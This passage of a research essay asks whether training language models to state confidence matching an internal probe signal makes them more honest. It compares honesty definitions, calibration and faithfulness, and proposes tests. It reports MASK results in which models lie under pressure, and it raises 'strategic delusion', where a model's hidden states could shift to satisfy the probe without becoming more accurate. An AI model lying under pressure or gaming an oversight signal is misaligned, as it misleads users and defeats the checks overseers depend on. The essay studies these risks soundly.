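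Suppose the disruption lowers accuracy on a set of questions from 70% to 30% and the model's average stated confidence from 70% to 40%. If the second model, given only the resulting text, lowers its rating from 70% to 60%, then 10 of the 30 points could have come from visible clues, such as a more hesitant chain of thought or a stranger answer. The other 20 points would be evidence that the first model's report depends on its own state. If both ratings fell equally, there would be no such evidence.

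| Change to the first model, same question | Report based on its own state | Report based on visible features |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt recall, so accuracy falls | falls more than the second model's | falls only as much as the second model's |
| Add equally strong noise that leaves accuracy unchanged | stays about the same | stays about the same |
| Teach it the missing fact, so accuracy rises | rises more than the second model's | rises only as much as the second model's |

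The middle row is a control for a false positive. A model might state lower confidence whenever something disturbs its hidden states, whether or not it has lost the fact. Its report would then depend on its internal state but still carry little information about correctness.

Teaching new facts is probably the easiest version to run, and it resembles Binder and colleagues' behaviour-change experiment. After confidence training, the researcher would fine-tune the model on a few hundred facts it had lacked, with no confidence labels, and then ask about them in new wording. The test should also include similar facts the model still lacks. If confidence rose equally on both groups, the extra fine-tuning would have made the model more confident overall. If it rose mainly on the newly learned facts, and by more than the second model's ratings of the same answers did, a guess about how hard the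 questions look could not explain the rise.

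## Does matching stated confidence to the internal signal make a model more honest?

More accurate confidence statements give users better information, but whether they make a model more honest depends on how honesty is defined. Honesty may require stated confidence that matches how often the model is right (calibration), stated confidence that matches the model's own uncertainty (faithfulness), or only that the model doesn't assert what it doesn't believe (sincerity). Published definitions differ, and confidence training improves honesty under some of them but makes no difference under others.

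### Definitions of honesty

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system, each of which must hold for every statement $S$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}\\
\text{Honest:}\quad & \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)\\
\text{Undeluded:}\quad & \text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}
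\end{aligned}$$

A model that believes York was the first UK City of Culture and says so is honest but mistaken. Honesty in this sense means saying what one believes, and it does not require calibration. Evans and colleagues include calibration in a looser ideal, "broad truthfulness", along with openness about the limits of one's knowledge.

In "Truthful AI", Evans et al. (2021) recommend holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because people can check whether a statement is true without working out what the system believes. Under their proposed standard, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They add that a statement that is more likely true than false could still fail the standard if it suggests much more confidence than is justified.

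Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, also separate honesty from accuracy. They define lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They take the model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They complain that developers often present accuracy tests as honesty tests, so a model can look more honest just because it knows more.

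*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as "the capacity to state what they believe and what is factually accurate". A model that wrongly believes the answer to a question is York can't do both, so this definition doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

None of these definitions allows for degrees of belief, which a confidence report needs. Yona and colleagues' definition of faithfulness does allow for them. Under that definition, a model loses points for sounding sure of a guess and for hedging an answer it gives every time it is asked.

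Part of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in what a stated confidence means. "York, 85" can mean that answers like this one are right 85% of the time, which is a claim about the world that can be tested by measuring calibration. It can also mean "I am 85% confident", which is a claim about the model and is true if it matches the model's internal signal. Users probably want the first, but the wording of most prompts suggests the second.

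### A firm misconception stated at 90%

Suppose a model wrongly answers York in 90% of its samples and states 90% confidence. Its faithfulness, measured by answer agreement, is 1, but its squared error is 0.81. If York counts as the model's belief, the model is honest in Evans and colleagues' sense. Its stated confidence may even be well calibrated across many answers, since ten of every hundred answers given 90% confidence should be wrong.

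Whether the error is negligent depends on what the model could have checked. If it had a search tool, it could have found Glasgow, and not looking might count as negligence. The error is easier to excuse if the model had only its own weights and no internal sign that York was wrong.

Real misconceptions are a further problem because answer agreement and a probe can support different confidence levels. For the wrong answers that Qwen3-14B repeated in every option order, Xi and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 89% and a probe score of 0.67. Judged by answer agreement, 89% is the more faithful number because the answers hardly varied, but judged by the probe's score, it is far too high. Training the model to state 0.67 would make its stated confidence more accurate but less faithful on Yona and colleagues' measure.

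### A number learned from the difficulty of the question

A model might instead learn its confidence entirely from how hard a question looks. In the earlier example of 100 questions that look alike, suppose a model gives the same answer to a question every time and gets 70 of the questions right. If it states 70% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its faithfulness is only 0.7 because its answer agreement is always 1.0. Stating 100% instead would make its faithfulness perfect but raise its ECE to 0.30.

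The 70% can be honest even though it doesn't reflect what the model has recalled about a particular question. A person who says "about 70%, because I usually get that many of these right" is honestly estimating from their track record. The number would be misleading if they presented it as a sign of how clearly they remember this answer.

Training on a probe's scores doesn't rule this case out, because a probe can itself rely largely on difficulty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that probes can also rely on the length of the reasoning and the form of the answer.

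### A model that states its probe's score

A model that states the probe's score could be both calibrated and faithful if the probe reads something the model itself uses. The City of Culture answer shows how much this condition matters. The table compares the original answer with the relabelled one, assuming as before that eight of ten samples give York.

| | York, 85% | York, 66% |
|---|---|---|
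| The answer is true | no | no |
| The answer matches the model's belief, if it has one | yes | yes |
| Faithfulness, by answer agreement (0.80) | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Faithfulness, by the probe's score (0.665) | 0.82 | 0.995 |
| Squared error | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The relabelled answer has a lower squared error, but it is more faithful only if the probe's score is the right measure of the model's confidence.

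Evans and colleagues suggest two conditions for saying that an AI system has a belief, and we can also use them to test the probe. The belief should predict what the system does when it acts competently, and it should correspond naturally to the computations that cause this behaviour.

One could test the prediction with a scoring rule under which confidences of 66% and 85% call for different actions. Suppose the model gains one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one, and gets zero for abstaining. At a confidence of 0.85, answering York earns an average of 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.40 points, so the model should answer. At 0.665, it earns an average of 0.665 − 3 × 0.335 = −0.34 points, so the model should abstain. If abstentions over many questions followed the probe's score more closely than they followed the original stated confidence, that would be some reason to treat the score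 as the confidence the model acts on.

The causal condition looks harder to meet. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies probes, steering and patching to step-by-step mathematics and concludes that the hidden error signal is diagnostic and not causal. A probe can apparently detect a mistake from information that doesn't affect the model's own reasoning.

Fine-tuning could connect the internal signal to the model's stated confidence. The trained model would then report a real internal quantity, even if that quantity had no influence on the original model. But if the signal affects only the stated confidence, and not what the model looks up, declines to answer or corrects, it would still be a belief only in a weak sense.

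### What the researchers claim

The researchers who train these models mostly make modest claims about honesty. Xi and colleagues come closest to claiming a gain in honesty when they say in their ethics statement that better calibration should support "honest communication of uncertainty". Steyvers and colleagues motivate their work with the practical concern that users may unknowingly act on an error if an answer doesn't signal low confidence.

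Direct Confidence Alignment trains a model to state the token probability of its answer. Zhang and colleagues aim for transparency and consistency rather than accuracy, so their method is a purer attempt at faithfulness than Probe-SD. Eikema and colleagues also leave the correctness of the answers to earlier training.

The researchers disagree more about what the training does to the model. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that "general confidence awareness" emerges, because their trained models are better calibrated on tasks outside the training data. This claim goes further than their results, because calibration got slightly worse on everyday reasoning questions.

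The Gemma 3 4B experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows that training can produce stated confidence that separates right from wrong answers. Cacioli cautions that it does not show that "the model's underlying metacognitive capacity has changed", because the model may have learned surface features of questions it always or never gets right. Cacioli uses "metacognitive" only for this ability to separate answers, not to imply human-like introspection.

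Claims about metacognition in language models are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition. Some researchers use it for a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations, and others for little more than rereading an answer and revising it. Liu and colleagues consider it unclear whether models have metacognition or only mimic it.

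### Why the training might count as honesty

After training, the model's answers include some of the information about its likely errors that it already contained but left out. In Cacioli's Gemma experiment, before fine-tuning, probes at six combinations of layer and token had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.554, so a reader could have learned almost nothing from it about which answers to doubt. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.774.

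This argument also holds against Ren and colleagues' objection about accuracy in disguise. When Xi and colleagues started Probe-SD from the finished Qwen model, accuracy on TriviaQA was 72.9% before and after, while ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.031. The model conveyed less unwarranted certainty without knowing more. Conveying unwarranted certainty is a common way to mislead people without saying anything they could call a lie.

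Users also get the kind of benefit they expect from an honest adviser. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that has conflicting evidence or lacks key information about a patient. If it says "I don't know", a clinician reviews the case, whereas a confident guess may go unchecked.

The training is therefore an improvement by the standard of broad truthfulness, and this judgment doesn't require settling what the model believes. Most of the objections below are to the stronger claim that the model itself has become more honest.

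### Is a probe's score a belief?

If honesty means stating what one believes, matching stated confidence to a probe's score can count as honest only if the score measures belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences (degrees of confidence) to models are making literal claims of fact. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if models have them, the attributions may generally be false, because the experimental techniques may not track credences.

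The three figures for York give a reason for this worry. If the model has a single credence in York, at most one of the figures is exactly right, and we can't tell which from the techniques alone.

Token probabilities have a similar problem. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that they measure how likely each next token is, not how strongly a model believes something, and that converting them into credences requires a further account of how the two are related.

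Another reason to doubt that the probe's score is a belief is that the researcher chose what the probe predicts. A probe trained to detect whether a question is about a city would probably work very well, but nobody would call its score a belief. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, and belief requires more than that.

One reply is to give up the word "belief" and judge the statements by their truth and calibration, which Evans and colleagues recommend for much the same reason. The other is to look for better evidence of belief, such as the abstention test above. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), if researchers can determine what a system assesses to be true, they can define dishonesty as stating something it "believes" to be false. If they can't, honesty is "operationally undefined". Confidence training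 currently seems closer to the second case, so the objection holds against the claim that it makes models more honest in the strict sense, but not against the claim that it improves their calibration.

### Is the model only imitating a label?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to state a confidence of 66 because 66 appears in the training text. One could object that this is mimicry, like a student who has learned to say "I'm fairly sure" because teachers like to hear it.

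Imitation of the training labels explains the confidence a model states on its training data, but not on new questions. In Cacioli's comparison of real and shuffled confidence labels, both Gemma models reached a final training loss of about 0.11, so both had memorised their labels equally well. Only the model trained on real labels gave confidence that distinguished right answers from wrong ones on new questions, so it must derive its number from something in the question, the answer or its own state. People also learn to express confidence from examples and correction, and this doesn't make their later reports insincere. The model's honesty depends on what now determines its number, and finding that out requires causal tests of the trained model.

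The objection applies more strongly to the reasons given with the number. Probe-SD's training text keeps the reasons Qwen gave for its original numbers, so a student can learn to state a well-calibrated number and follow it with an unrelated explanation. A reader would naturally take the explanation as true. Leaving reasons out of the training text, or stating only the number, would avoid the problem but reduce readability somewhat.

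### Was there any dishonesty to remove?

The original overconfidence may have been a malfunction rather than deception. Cacioli calls it a "readout failure" in the Gemma study and a "routing problem" in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*. Consistent with this description, Ji, Yu and colleagues found in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* that how uncertain an answer sounds correlates only moderately with how much the model's answers vary in meaning. If so, correcting the model's stated confidence is useful, but it would be wrong to say that the model had been lying.

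The published definitions of lying support the objection. Ren and colleagues require intent. Evans and colleagues don't, but they require that something has selected the falsehood for the speaker's benefit. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers doesn't correct overconfidence, but it doesn't select for it either, because the wrong answer "York" gets no reward whether the model states 20% or 85% confidence.

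Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be what it says consistently when nobody pressures it. By that definition, if Qwen states about 85% every time it gets a neutral question about York, then it believes its confidence is about 85%, and there was never a gap between its statement and its belief, whatever the probe's score.

The overconfident model wasn't lying, but honesty requires more than not lying. An adviser who always sounds certain, without checking whether the certainty is justified, falls short of honesty even if they never mean to deceive. The term "negligent falsehood" describes this failure fairly well, and it doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions. It also shifts some of the responsibility to developers, who Evans and colleagues think could be sanctioned when a system negligently states falsehoods. A developer who releases a model unchanged after seeing a probe reveal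 its overconfidence is harder to excuse than the model.

This assessment would change if training had rewarded models for sounding sure, for instance because customers bought more from a confident salesperson. Overconfidence would then benefit the speaker, so it could count as a lie in Evans and colleagues' sense even if the model had no intentions.

### Claims that nobody asked about

Most of these experiments ask the model to state its confidence as a number. A model that answers "York, 66" might still write a travel guide that calls York the first UK City of Culture without hedging, and most readers never ask for a number.

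Eikema and colleagues provide a partial answer, because their training puts the hedge into the answer itself. They tested the fine-tuned models with an ordinary prompt that asks for a short answer and doesn't mention uncertainty. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original OLMo2 13B named Bruce Beresford. The fine-tuned model said it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley directed it. This is an odd answer, but the hedge at least warns the reader. Faithfulness improved on PopQA and also on two other sets of factual questions, where the average rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and 0.77.

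So the training can affect claims made without a request for confidence. But these are single-sentence answers to factual questions, the same format in which the model learned to hedge. They don't show whether it would hedge one doubtful date in the middle of a long article. There is less reason to expect this from methods that train only a final number, such as ConfTuner, because that training can leave even the confidence stated in the chain of thought unchanged.

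### Pressure to sound sure

An honest speaker stays honest when honesty is costly, and ordinary calibration tests don't impose any cost. The MASK benchmark does. Each of its 1,500 examples has a factual proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and two kinds of prompt:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal.
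2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the proposition is simply true or false.
3. A judge model works out which version of the fact each response commits to, and a program compares the pressured statement with the neutral answers.

Ren and colleagues list figures for ten models, and the share of examples containing a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of the ten was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. The examples that were neither lies nor explicitly honest were evasions, refusals or cases without a clear belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier and had no special confidence training. The results show that a model that can give the right answer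 may still misstate it under pressure, and an accurate internal signal of its uncertainty may not prevent this.

MASK also couldn't detect a mismatch between stated confidence and the internal signal, the failure that matters most here, because it compares propositions and ignores degrees of confidence. A model whose internal signal gives York 66% but that tells a customer it is 99% sure would count as honest, since the answer is York both times. The benchmark also sets aside the uncertain cases that confidence training is supposed to improve, because it counts inconsistent answers as "no belief". A model that answers York 80% of the time would say York in all three neutral responses only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

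A suitable test would ask for confidence in the same answer twice, once neutrally and once under pressure, and measure the difference:

$$\Delta = c_{\text{pressure}} - c_{\text{neutral}}$$

The pressure prompt might ask for a press statement from York's tourist office, with a note on how certain the claim is. Suppose the original model states 85% confidence when asked neutrally and 95% under pressure, while the trained model states 66% and 95%. The difference has grown from 10 points to 29, but the press statement is no more misleading than before. The test should therefore also compare the confidence stated under pressure with accuracy. If the trained model stated 70% under pressure, the training would have improved its behaviour beyond quiz questions.

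Training directly against such pressure has its own risk, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for false statements and for agreement between its statements and beliefs, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehoods. Something similar could happen to a confidence-trained model if it were rewarded for matching a probe while users also rewarded it for sounding sure. Its hidden states could shift until the probe's score was also high, closing the gap between internal and stated confidence without making the model more accurate. Probe-SD largely avoids this because the probe scores the original model's responses once, before the student's training begins. A developer who put the probe inside a reinforcement learning loop would need to keep checking its scores against whether the answers were correct.
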